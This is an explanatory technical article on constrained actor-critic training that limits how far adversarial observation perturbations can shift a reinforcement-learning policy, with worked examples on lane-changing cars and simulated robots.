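# Actor-critic training that bounds how far an attack on observations can shift a policy

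## False observations and the constrained training problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most reinforcement learning now uses neural networks, which have a known weakness: a small, carefully chosen change to the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the output. A slightly false sensor reading can therefore lead an agent to take a badly wrong action.

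Researchers have proposed many defences. One family limits how far a false reading may move the agent's choice of action, then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit. Most of the experiments use driving simulators, and a simulated car is also a convenient example for introducing the terms.

### A car choosing its lane

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities.

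He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, set up such a process for a car on a simulated highway. At each step the car reads 16 numbers. Three are its own acceleration, speed and turning rate, twelve give the speed and distance of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and the two neighbouring lanes, and the last is the index of its lane. The car can keep its lane, move left or move right, while a separate car-following model sets its speed. The reward at each step is mostly speed in metres per second divided by 35, so driving at 28 m/s earns 0.8. The reward falls by 0.1 when the vehicle in front is nearer than 30 metres and by 0.1 for a collision, with further deductions for changing lane above 20 m/s and for turning too sharply at high speed.

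A policy maps an observation to a probability for each action or, in some designs, directly to one action. On a fairly open road, a policy for this car might give probability 0.8 to keeping the lane and 0.1 to each lane change. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now, and a car that received a reward of 0.8 at every step forever would have a return of 16. The traffic and the policy's own probabilities both make the return random, so training aims for the highest expected return.

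Actor-critic methods train two networks: an actor, which represents the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return Q(s, a) that follows action a in state s. In *SECRM-2D* (2024), which applies this method to route-following cars, the critic's training target is the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the estimated return from the next state, where the actor chooses the next action. If the reward is 0.8, the next estimate is 15 and γ = 0.95, the target is 0.8 + 14.25 = 15.05. If the critic's current estimate is 14.5, the update raises it. The actor's update then shifts probability towards actions with higher estimates.

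The critic learns partly from its own estimates, and two devices make this circular arrangement workable. A replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state, and a marker for whether the episode ended), and each update draws a batch of them, so the same stretch of traffic can be used in many updates. A target network, which is a slow-moving copy of the critic, supplies the estimate used in the training target. Without the copy, every change to the critic would immediately change the target it is trained to match. At each update, He and colleagues keep 99.5% of the copy's old weights and mix in 0.5% of the critic's.

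### False readings of an unchanged world

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced what has become the usual formal model of false observations. An adversary shows the agent a false state s̃ in place of the true state s. The agent draws its action from the policy at s̃, but the environment still transitions from s. In their example, a car plans its route using its GPS position and may hit a wall because the coordinates are slightly off.

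Suppose the vehicle in front on the highway is 25 metres away, but the false reading is 35. The policy responds as if the gap were comfortable, while the reward function uses the true distance and still subtracts 0.1. An observation attack is this kind of change to what the agent observes, chosen within a stated limit to mislead it. Zhang and colleagues also use the adversary to represent the worst case of ordinary sensor error.

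The limit on the attack matters a good deal. A common choice is to cap the change to each observed number at some amount δ. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) apply this cap to simulated robots. They follow earlier work in setting δ separately for each task, using 0.15 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and 0.05 for Walker2d, a two-legged walker. He et al. instead let the attack rescale the readings and add an offset, both within bounds.

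Without a limit on the attack, an adversary can show the agent any state and so make observation worthless. Zhang and colleagues give a small example with three states. The policy that is best without an attack gets zero reward once the adversary can show it the wrong state every time, whereas a policy that picks actions at random is unaffected and still gets some reward. More generally, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that training against an extremely broad set of disturbances produces a trivial policy that gives every action equal probability in every state. The limit can also be too tight to be useful. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that overly aggressive attacks can make the task unsolvable and destroy the signal from which the agent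 learns, while overly weak ones produce no worthwhile robustness.

One way for attackers who know the policy network to find a damaging reading is to compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, then change the input in the direction that changes the output most. The simplest version takes a single step. Keeping the network secret only partly protects it. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence that attacks built against one learning algorithm also work against agents trained with another. It also ranks changes to observations among the most studied attacks on these systems.

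A related literature studies changes in the dynamics, meaning the rule that determines how the world moves from one state to the next. On a wet road, for example, a car's readings may all be correct while the same steering command has a different effect. Both literatures use the word "robust", and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing them, since some papers titled "robust reinforcement learning" concern only uncertain transition rules. Schott and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how the harm spreads. A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas altered dynamics change the next state directly, and with it everything that follows. Because a false observation can do harm only through the agent's action, limiting how much the policy responds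 to it is a sensible defence, but the same limit does not address altered dynamics. If the action distribution barely moves, a false observation can barely affect the return. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound to this effect, showing that the most an attack can reduce a policy's value is a constant times the largest change it can cause in the action probabilities.

### Measuring how far the policy moves

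The policy shift is the distance between the policy's output on the true observation and its output on the attacked one. Papers also use the terms policy variation and policy consistency. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) groups several earlier defences under consistency or smoothness. Constraining the shift requires choosing a distance measure, and the choice affects what the constraint permits.

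For example, the car's policy on the open road might assign probabilities p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to keeping the lane, moving left and moving right. An attack that makes the vehicle in front appear closer might change them to q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.1|) = 0.2.

A distance of 0.2 means that a fifth of the probability has moved. In this case, all of that fifth moved from keeping the lane to moving left. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common.

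The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the first distribution:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(1) ≈ 0.120 nats,

a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. The order of the arguments matters: KL(q‖p) is about 0.157. The divergence also has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an action that the first one uses. Its attraction is mostly practical. For many common policies it has a simple formula where total variation does not, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, guarantees that total variation is never more than √(KL/2). Here that ceiling is about 0.245, against the true 0.2. Both Zhang and colleagues and Andam and colleagues use the inequality to replace total variation with KL in their training code.

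Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the midpoint of the two, m = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ≈ ½ (0.0375 + 0.0291) ≈ 0.033 nats.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, about 0.693 nats. In their lane-change work, He and colleagues chose it partly because it is finite for any pair of policies. They give its maximum as 1, which is the same limit in base-2 logarithms.

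These three distances compare probabilities. Many driving agents instead have a policy that outputs a single action, such as an acceleration and a steering angle, and the natural measure for them is the squared action difference, ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖². *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) constrains its expected value. If the true reading leads to an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² and the attacked one to 0.4 m/s², the squared difference is 0.36. Unlike the distances between probabilities, this measure depends on the units, so when the action has several components, poor scaling can let one of them dominate the sum.

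Continuous policies often draw the action from a bell curve around a mean that the network computes. If the curve's spread σ is the same for both readings, the KL divergence equals the squared difference of the means divided by 2σ². The two accelerations above are 0.72 nats apart when σ is 0.5, and 18 nats apart when σ is 0.1. So a policy can lower its shift as measured by KL divergence by acting more randomly, without responding any less to the false reading. This can distort comparisons of robustness figures between policies with different amounts of randomness.

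A threshold can therefore be interpreted only if its measure is given. The lane-change shift computed above would satisfy a limit of 0.05 under JS divergence but exceed it under total variation or KL divergence.

### The highest return within a threshold

The training problem now takes a line to write:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ε.

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected policy shift under attack, and the threshold ε is the largest shift the designer will accept. Specific algorithms, such as the constrained observation-robust actor-critic (COR-AC) of He and colleagues, specify the distance used to measure the shift and the method for finding the attack.

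The training problem combines maximising return with a limit on policy shift because neither is enough alone. An agent that ignored its sensors would have a policy shift of zero but would drive terribly. Training only to maximise return doesn't reward steadiness under attack, except where steadiness also helps on clean observations.

Two details of the formulation weaken its guarantee. First, the constraint applies to an average over states. With total variation as the measure, an average of 0.01 allows a shift of 0.2 in one state out of twenty and none elsewhere, and those few states could be the dangerous ones. The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved uses the maximum over states for this reason. Second, the adversary in He and colleagues' formulation looks for the reading that changes the policy most, whereas the one in Zhang and colleagues' theory looks for the readings that reduce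 the return most. These can be quite different, because a large shift between two equally good lanes is harmless, while even a small increase in the probability of swerving into an occupied lane is harmful.

Gradient methods do not handle a hard limit directly. The usual remedy is to fold the limit into the objective by means of a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ (ε − C(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier. When the shift exceeds the threshold, the bracket is negative and the objective falls by λ for each unit of excess. This reproduces the original problem if an opponent chooses λ to minimise L after the policy is fixed. The opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ if the policy breaks the limit, but otherwise can do no better than λ = 0 (or any λ if the shift is exactly at the threshold), which makes L equal to the return. The best policy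 against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit. In practice, algorithms often solve the problem in the other order, finding the best policy for each λ and then the λ that gives the lowest value. The two orders can give different values, and the difference is called the duality gap.

Training does neither search in full. It alternates small steps. With the dual variable held still, the policy's parameters θ move uphill on the Lagrangian:

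θ ← θ + ν₁ (∇J − λ ∇C).

Then, with the policy held still, the dual variable moves according to how far the measured shift lies from the threshold:

λ ← [λ + ν₂ (C − ε)]₊.

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are step sizes, and the bracket with the plus sign means that a negative result is replaced by zero. Andam and colleagues use updates of this form with a limit on lost return instead of a limit on shift, and *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same cut-off at zero. If the shift exceeds its limit, λ rises and the next policy updates give more weight to reducing the shift; λ falls again when the shift is below the limit. An actor-critic method uses the critic's estimates for J and estimates C from a replay buffer batch and attacked copies of its observations.

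A one-variable example shows what the dual variable measures. Suppose a policy reacts with strength x to one observed feature, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead. This gives a return of 2x − x², which rises until x = 1 and then falls as the policy overreacts. An attacker who falsifies the feature shifts the policy by x². At x = 0 the policy ignores the feature, so falsifying it has no effect, but the policy also gets no return from using it.

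Without a limit the best choice is x = 1, for a return of 1 and a shift of 1. With a threshold ε the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = 2x − x² + λ (ε − x²).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 2 − 2x − 2λx = 0, so x = 1/(1 + λ). If the threshold ε is below 1, the limit binds, so x² = ε. These two equations determine x and λ.

| Threshold ε | Strength x | Return | Dual variable λ |
|---|---|---|---|
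| 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 4 |

The last column gives the dual variable λ, which is the rate at which the best attainable return rises as the threshold ε is loosened. That return is 2√ε − ε, and its slope is 1/√ε − 1, which equals λ because x = √ε and λ = 1/x − 1. Loosening the threshold from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the return from 0.75 to about 0.7598, a gain of 0.98 per unit of threshold, close to the predicted 1. (The match is exact only for vanishingly small changes.) Loosening it from 0.04 to 0.041 raises the return by about 3.97 per unit, against a dual variable of 4. In this example, tightening the threshold reduces the return slowly at first and faster later. Going from 1 to 0.25 removes a quarter of the return, and going from 0.25 to 0.04 removes more than half of what is left.

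The alternating updates find these values without solving the equations. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the threshold is 0.25. The best response is x = 1, the shift exceeds the threshold by 0.75, and a dual step of size one raises λ to 0.75. The best response is then x ≈ 0.57, with a shift of about 0.33. This is still too high, so λ rises to about 0.83 and continues towards 1 in smaller and smaller steps. Training a real policy network is not this smooth, but the dual variable is still informative. If λ settles at zero, this indicates that the limit does not reduce return, while a large λ indicates that loosening the threshold slightly might raise return considerably. The size of λ can't be compared across tasks, because doubling every reward doubles it, and switching from total variation to JS divergence also changes it.

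A designer could also skip the second update and choose λ by hand before training. Andam and colleagues point out that the established defences that add a weighted robustness term to the training objective do this, since their weight is a fixed Lagrange multiplier. In the example, a fixed weight of 1 gives a shift of 0.25. If the feature becomes more valuable, so that the return is 4x − x², the same weight gives x = 1 and a shift of 1, four times the intended limit. A dual variable that responds to the violation would rise to 3 and hold the policy at x = 0.5.

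## Penalising policy shift with a fixed weight

The fixed weight is the older of the two designs. Zhang and colleagues used one in 2020 to penalise policy shift, and they also developed a theory of how much false observations can reduce an agent's performance.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by giving each state s a set B(s) of false states that an adversary may show the agent in place of s. They call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary is a fixed function that picks one member of B(s) based only on the current true state s. In their experiments, B(s) allows each observed number to change by at most δ.

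For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the false states it can show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. A most damaging adversary therefore exists, and a standard iterative calculation gives the policy's value against it.

Choosing the policy is harder. An ordinary decision process has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state, but Zhang and colleagues proved that a state-adversarial process may not, at least among policies that look only at the current observation. The proof uses their three-state example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and an adversary that may show any state in place of any other. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state 1, action 1 earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and the other choices earn nothing.

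An agent that always takes action 1 has a return of 100 from states 2 and 3, but if it starts in state 1 it stays there and gets nothing. An agent that chooses each action by coin toss has a return of 50 from every state. A policy that was best from every state would need a return of 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would have to take action 1 there whatever it observed, including a false reading of state 1. Only the policy that always takes action 1 does this, and it does worse than the coin toss from state 1, so no policy is best from every state.

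This is a problem if "best" means best from every starting state, but training normally maximises an average over starting states. With three equally likely starts, always taking action 1 scores about 67 and flipping the coin scores 50, so always taking action 1 is better on average, even though it does badly from state 1.

Memory can also help. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, a follow-up with the same lead authors, an agent crosses a small grid while the adversary misreports its position by one cell. The best policy for the undisturbed grid repeatedly runs into a trap. Against a fixed adversary, a planner that used the history of observations earned close to the full reward. A policy can be fragile simply because neighbouring cells require different actions. An oversensitive network can't explain the failure here, because these grid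 policies contained no neural network.

### What a given shift can cost

Write V(s) for the policy's expected return from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) for its expected return under the worst adversary. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and s̃ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)),

where α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|,

and max |R| is the largest size of any single reward. The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and applies a bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) on how far the returns of two policies can differ. The factor 1 − γ appears squared because the adversary gets a new chance at every step, and each wrong action can spoil all the steps after it.

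For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the largest shift in any state is below about 0.01. A shift of 0.2, as in the lane-change example, gives an uninformative bound of 3,960.

Trained agents are also far outside the range where the theorem is informative. For a penalised agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.123 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation could then be up to 0.248, for which the theorem bounds the loss at about 4,900 times the largest reward.

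Some of this looseness is unavoidable. For example, a car might receive a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a road, and −1 for the step on which it leaves and every step after that. A policy that never leaves has a return of 100. If an attack gives it a 1% chance of leaving at each step, a shift of only 0.01, the expected return drops to about −0.5. No theorem that covers every decision process could guarantee much at that shift. A useful guarantee would have to take into account how much mistakes reduce the return in the task at hand.

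The proof also seems to omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from its first term. Restoring it makes α equal to 2/(1 − γ)² · max |R|, or 20,000 in this example, so the conclusion doesn't change. The theorem gives a reason to make the shift small, but at ordinary discount factors it doesn't help in deciding how small.

### The penalty for two kinds of actor

Zhang and colleagues built the penalty into two actor-critic methods. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update may change the policy. Its actor computes the mean μ(s) of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action, and the spread σ is the same in every state. For an action with one component, the penalty is

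½ · sum over visited states of max over s̃ in B(s) of (μ(s̃) − μ(s))² / σ².

With several components, each squared difference is divided by its own σ² and the results are added. Each state's term is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread. The penalty sums these terms over the states in the agent's recent experience, which is easier to optimise than the theorem's worst case over states. The training loss includes this penalty multiplied by a weight κ.

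The second method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), has an actor that outputs a single action. Total variation is no use here, because it equals 1 for any two different actions, however close. Zhang and colleagues get round this by supposing that bell-curve noise of spread σ blurs each action. For small differences, the total variation between the blurred actions is proportional to the distance between the originals, and the penalty becomes

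√(2/π) · (1/σ) · sum over sampled states of max over s̃ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖.

(The constant measures total variation at twice the theorem's scale, but this only rescales κ.) Unlike the first penalty, this one doesn't square the distance, so it pushes equally hard until the shift is zero instead of weakening as the shift shrinks.

Both penalties contain a maximum over false observations, which is hard to find. Ordinary gradient ascent can't start from the true observation, because the shift has its minimum there and the gradient is zero. One remedy is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Zhang and colleagues ran ten such steps for PPO and five for DDPG. The search may still miss the worst false observation, so training can reduce the shift it finds and leave a larger one nearby.

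The other remedy, convex relaxation, overestimates the shift rather than underestimating it. It replaces the curve of each nonlinear unit in the network with a simple region that contains it, then computes an upper bound on the shift over all observations in B(s). Training lowers this bound, which also serves as a guarantee for the finished agent, though the true shift may be far below it. The version they used takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. They avoided the fastest version because its loose bounds can make training unstable.

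Both penalties were phased in gradually. With PPO, the attack limit δ grew from zero to its final value over the first three-quarters of training. With DDPG, the actor trained without a penalty for the first million steps, half of the total, before δ began to rise.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weight κ by grid search. For PPO they tried six values from 0.003 to 1. For DDPG they searched from 0.1 to 3 on two simple tasks and from 30 to 1,000 on the other three, so the candidates spanned a factor of ten thousand. They attribute the lower range to the simple tasks having few dimensions. The size of the rewards may also matter, since DDPG trained on unscaled rewards and the penalty was weighed against them.

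### Results on simulated robots

The experiments used standard tasks in a physics simulator, most of which involved walking or running robots. Each trained agent faced five attacks. One added random noise, and another used the critic from training to steer the agent towards actions with low estimated value. The "maximal action difference" attack searched for the largest policy shift, which is what the penalty targets. The "robust Sarsa" attack trained a new critic on the finished policy and used it to find observations that led to low-value actions. The fifth attack combined maximal action difference with robust Sarsa.

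Each cell below gives the average total reward per episode without an attack, then under the most damaging of the five.

| Method and task | δ | No penalty | Penalty, noisy search | Penalty, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
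| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty raised the reward under attack in all eight rows. It often raised the reward without an attack too, most clearly for Humanoid, Ant and the DDPG walker. Luck in training is unlikely to explain these gains, because the DDPG rows show the median agent of eleven training runs and Zhang and colleagues repeated the PPO training at least fifteen times per task. Rewards still varied a lot between episodes, and the last figure in the table, 1,986, has a standard deviation of 1,993.

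Neither way of finding the worst observation was consistently better. Relaxation did far better on the pendulum, where the agents trained with the noisy search may have kept a weakness that the search had missed. The noisy search did better under attack on all three PPO tasks.

The results for individual attacks are more informative than the totals. For the Hopper agent trained with PPO and relaxation, the attack that searched for the largest policy shift lowered the reward from 3,704 to 3,443, or about 7%. Robust Sarsa, under the same limit δ, lowered it to 1,236. The penalty protected the agent fairly well against the attack it resembles, but a smaller, better-aimed shift could still reduce the reward much more.

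Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalty with training under attack. PPO agents that were attacked at every training step scored about 6 on Hopper, even in tests without an attack. This was a weak baseline, however, because the attack showed the agent observations with a low estimated value, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, need not lead to bad actions in the true state.

A third version of the penalty is for deep Q-networks, which have no actor and take the action with the highest estimated return. In the video game Pong, changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The penalised agents still scored 21. With relaxation, the guarantee covered every action they took in the Pong test episodes and just under half in the game RoadRunner.

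A year later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tested the penalised PPO agents against a stronger adversary trained by reinforcement learning. On Walker2d, the learned adversary reduced their reward to 2,908, from a low of 3,668 under the older attacks. On Ant, it reduced their reward to 2,511, from a low of 3,412. Ordinary PPO agents did much worse, with negative rewards on Ant and HalfCheetah because the adversary made them move backwards.

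In the same experiments, the penalty also reduced reward when there was no attack. On HalfCheetah, the penalised agent earned 3,632 without an attack, while the ordinary agent earned 7,117. Under the learned adversary, the penalised agent earned 3,028 and the ordinary one −660. If total reward is all that matters, the penalised agent is the better choice only when attacks occur in about half of all episodes or more. A larger weight didn't fix the remaining weakness either. With κ at 1.0, Hopper's reward without an attack fell to 1,436, and its reward under attack was still lower than that of agents trained against a learned adversary.

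These figures are now out of date. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports agents that smooth their decisions by adding random noise to the observation and aggregating the results. Its PPO version earned 1.58 times the reward of the best earlier robust agents without smoothing, and its Q-network version earned 2.70 times.

### The same penalty, aimed at faster learning

In the same month, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed nearly the same penalty, but to help agents learn from less data. In physical tasks, similar states usually call for similar actions, so penalising abrupt changes in action rules out many bad policies early.

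For policies that output probabilities, the penalty measures the shift with Jeffreys divergence, the average of the KL divergence in its two directions, which is about 0.139 nats in the lane-change example. For policies that output a single action, it uses the squared distance between actions. One variant penalises the critic instead of the actor, so that the estimated return changes little when the observation does. Across ten random initialisations per task, the penalised agents reached higher average rewards than the ordinary ones. In tests with false readings on two tasks, their reward also declined more slowly as the disturbance grew.

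Shen and colleagues chose the weight by searching from 0.01 to 100, and the attack limit δ by searching from 0.00001 to 0.1. Tuning δ makes sense for their purpose, since it is just another setting that affects learning. It would be odd in a defence, because δ describes what the attacker can do, which the designer can't choose.

### Choosing a weight or choosing a threshold

A fixed penalty weight doesn't determine how far the trained policy can shift. Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG agents with each action component scaled from −1 to 1, and the guaranteed limit on the change in action was 0.05 for Hopper and 0.79 for the pendulum. For PPO with δ at 0.075, the guaranteed limit on KL divergence was 0.12 nats for Hopper and 3.5 for Humanoid. The tasks also differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the weight, but they show that tuning a penalty for each task can still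 leave very different amounts of shift.

The effect of a fixed weight depends on the scale of the rewards. In the earlier one-variable example, a weight of 1 gave a shift of 0.25. Doubling every reward leaves the task unchanged, but the same weight then gives a shift of 0.44. A threshold of 0.25 would limit the shift to 0.25 in both cases. A similar change can occur within a single training run, because the estimated returns usually grow as the agent improves while the weight stays fixed.

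Sometimes no weight produces the wanted shift. Suppose the return rises by 2 for each unit of shift, up to a shift of 1. A weight of 1.9 then leaves the shift at 1, and a weight of 2.1 drives it to 0. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, reports a similar result. Its experiment trained a linear classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, using the same twenty numbers first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for a dual variable. Nineteen of the weights ended at one extreme or the other, and the remaining one overshot to 75%. The dual variable reached the target with fifteen of the twenty step sizes. The difference is large, but the paper was written to argue for constraints, and a linear classifier is easier to control than a policy that generates its own training data.

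The designer has to choose the threshold too, and the theorem doesn't give a practical value. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 when the largest return is 100, the shift would have to stay below 0.0005 in every state, far below what the relaxation could guarantee for the penalised PPO agents. In practice the designer would try several thresholds and compare the results, much as others try several weights. In well-behaved problems such as the one-variable example, the two searches go through the same policies, because every binding threshold has a matching weight. The designer must also set a step size and a starting value for the dual variable.

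A threshold saves little for a designer who already plans to train a dozen agents and keep the one that does best under attack. It is more useful while the reward function is still changing because, unlike a tuned weight, it keeps its meaning when the rewards change. Anyone can also attack the finished policy and measure whether its shift stays within the threshold. A threshold carried over from another task needs more caution, because the same shift may be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash in traffic.

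## Lane changes on a highway with COR-AC

COR-AC, which He and colleagues developed for the lane-changing car described earlier, limits the policy shift with a threshold instead of a hand-chosen weight. They cap the average shift at 0.0001 during training, then test the car on false readings.

### The constraint and the attack

The formal model is a constrained observation-robust Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a perturbation Δ that turns a true observation into a false one and a function c that measures the resulting policy shift. The average of c must be at most ε.

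The perturbation rescales the observation and then adds an offset:

s̃ = Δₘ s + Δₐ.

The multiplier Δₘ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, and the offset Δₐ from −0.05 to 0.05. The inputs are in metres, metres per second and similar units, and He and colleagues don't mention rescaling them. If the network receives the raw numbers, the offset hardly matters, since it changes a distance by at most five centimetres, whereas the multiplier can make a gap of 25 metres look like 20 or 30.

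The function c covers one transition, from a state s to the next state s′. It applies the same perturbation to both and adds the two Jensen–Shannon divergences:

c(s, s′, Δ) = JS(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)) + JS(π(·|s′), π(·|s̃′)).

Nearly every state on a drive ends one transition and begins the next, so it counts twice. The average of c is therefore about twice the average divergence for a single observation.

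It is unclear how many numbers the attacker controls. The settings list one bound for the multiplier and one for the offset, which could mean a single pair of numbers shared by all 16 inputs or a separate pair for each input, 32 numbers in total. Separate pairs would let the attacker distort the relation between inputs much more. Suppose the car drives at 28 m/s behind a vehicle doing 25 m/s. A shared multiplier can only make the closing speed of 3 m/s look like something between 2.4 and 3.6 m/s. With separate multipliers, the attacker could lower the car's own speed reading to 22.4 m/s and raise the other vehicle's to 30 m/s, so the vehicle in front would seem to be pulling away.

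He and colleagues search for the perturbation with Bayesian optimisation, which works best with few unknowns. This suggests that the attacker has only two numbers to choose. The search fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the perturbations tried so far. For any untried perturbation, the model predicts the shift and gives an uncertainty. The search then tries the perturbation with the highest upper confidence bound (the predicted shift plus an allowance for uncertainty), measures the actual shift and refits the model. It needs only the policy's outputs, so it is not hindered by the zero gradient at the true observation, which led Zhang and colleagues to add noise to their search.

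An attacker limited to two numbers would be weak compared with those in later work. For example, the attacker in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* can change every input separately, up to a cap, and tries to cause unsafe actions over several steps.

### One training iteration

Each iteration begins with a set number of driving steps. At each step, the agent observes the true state, draws an action from its policy and stores the transition. The car never acts on a false reading during training, so the replay buffer contains no examples of the situations a deceived car would get into.

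The algorithm then draws a batch of transitions from the buffer and runs the Bayesian search for the perturbation Δ* with the highest average c over the batch. It uses the same Δ* for every state in the batch.

The actor's update comes next. It raises

average over the batch of [Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − λ c(s, s′, Δ*)],

where Q is the lower of two critics' estimates for each action. Training two critics and using the lower estimate is a common protection against overestimated returns. Because the car has only three actions, the algorithm can calculate the sum exactly instead of sampling an action.

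The constraint affects the actor directly only if the code differentiates through c. Action probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the same fixed number λc from every action's estimate would leave the actor's gradient unchanged. If the code calculated c during the attack search and reused it as a constant, the constraint would have no direct effect on the actor, and no error message would appear. The published equations don't specify whether to differentiate through c.

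Each critic then moves towards the target

y = r + γ [Σₐ π(a|s′) Q̂(s′, a) − λ c(s, s′, Δ*)],

where Q̂ is the lower of the estimates from the two target networks. For example, suppose the reward is 0.7, the policy at the next state is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the estimates there are 15, 14 and 13.5. The average estimate is 14.75. With γ = 0.95 and no constraint, the target is 0.7 + 0.95 × 14.75 ≈ 14.71. If λ is 4 and c is 0.05, the weighted shift is 0.2 and the target falls to about 14.52.

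The critic's estimates feed into its own later targets, so these deductions accumulate. The critic learns to estimate the return minus a discounted sum of the deductions for all future shifts. Zhang and colleagues' penalty doesn't have this effect because it acts only on the actor. COR-AC also makes an action less attractive if it leads into traffic where the policy is easy to mislead. The second divergence in c contributes to this because the action affects the next state but not the current one.

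COR-AC then updates the dual variable λ by minimising the loss λ(ε − c), averaged over the batch, which gives the dual update described earlier. The iteration ends with a small update to the target networks.

The three updates have the same form as those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) derives the version for a finite list of actions. SAC subtracts α log π(a|s) where COR-AC subtracts λc. On average, SAC's term adds α times the entropy of the policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. COR-AC has no entropy term, but it adjusts λ during training to bring the shift to its threshold, much as SAC can adjust α to bring the entropy to a target.

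### What a threshold of 0.0001 allows

For small changes in the probabilities, the JS divergence is approximately

JS ≈ ⅛ Σ (change in probability)² / probability, in nats.

The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same, so the first nonzero term in its expansion around that point is the squared one. *Robust Quantum Sensing with Multiparameter Decorrelation* (2024) derives this kind of expansion for a physics problem.

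Suppose the car is equally likely to keep its lane or move left, and an attack shifts a probability of d from one action to the other. The formula gives d²/2 nats, or about 0.72d² in the base-2 units that He and colleagues appear to use. The threshold covers two divergences, so each can average 0.00005. Solving 0.72d² = 0.00005 gives d ≈ 0.0083, so the attack can change a probability of 50% to about 50.8%, or to 51% if the divergences are measured in nats.

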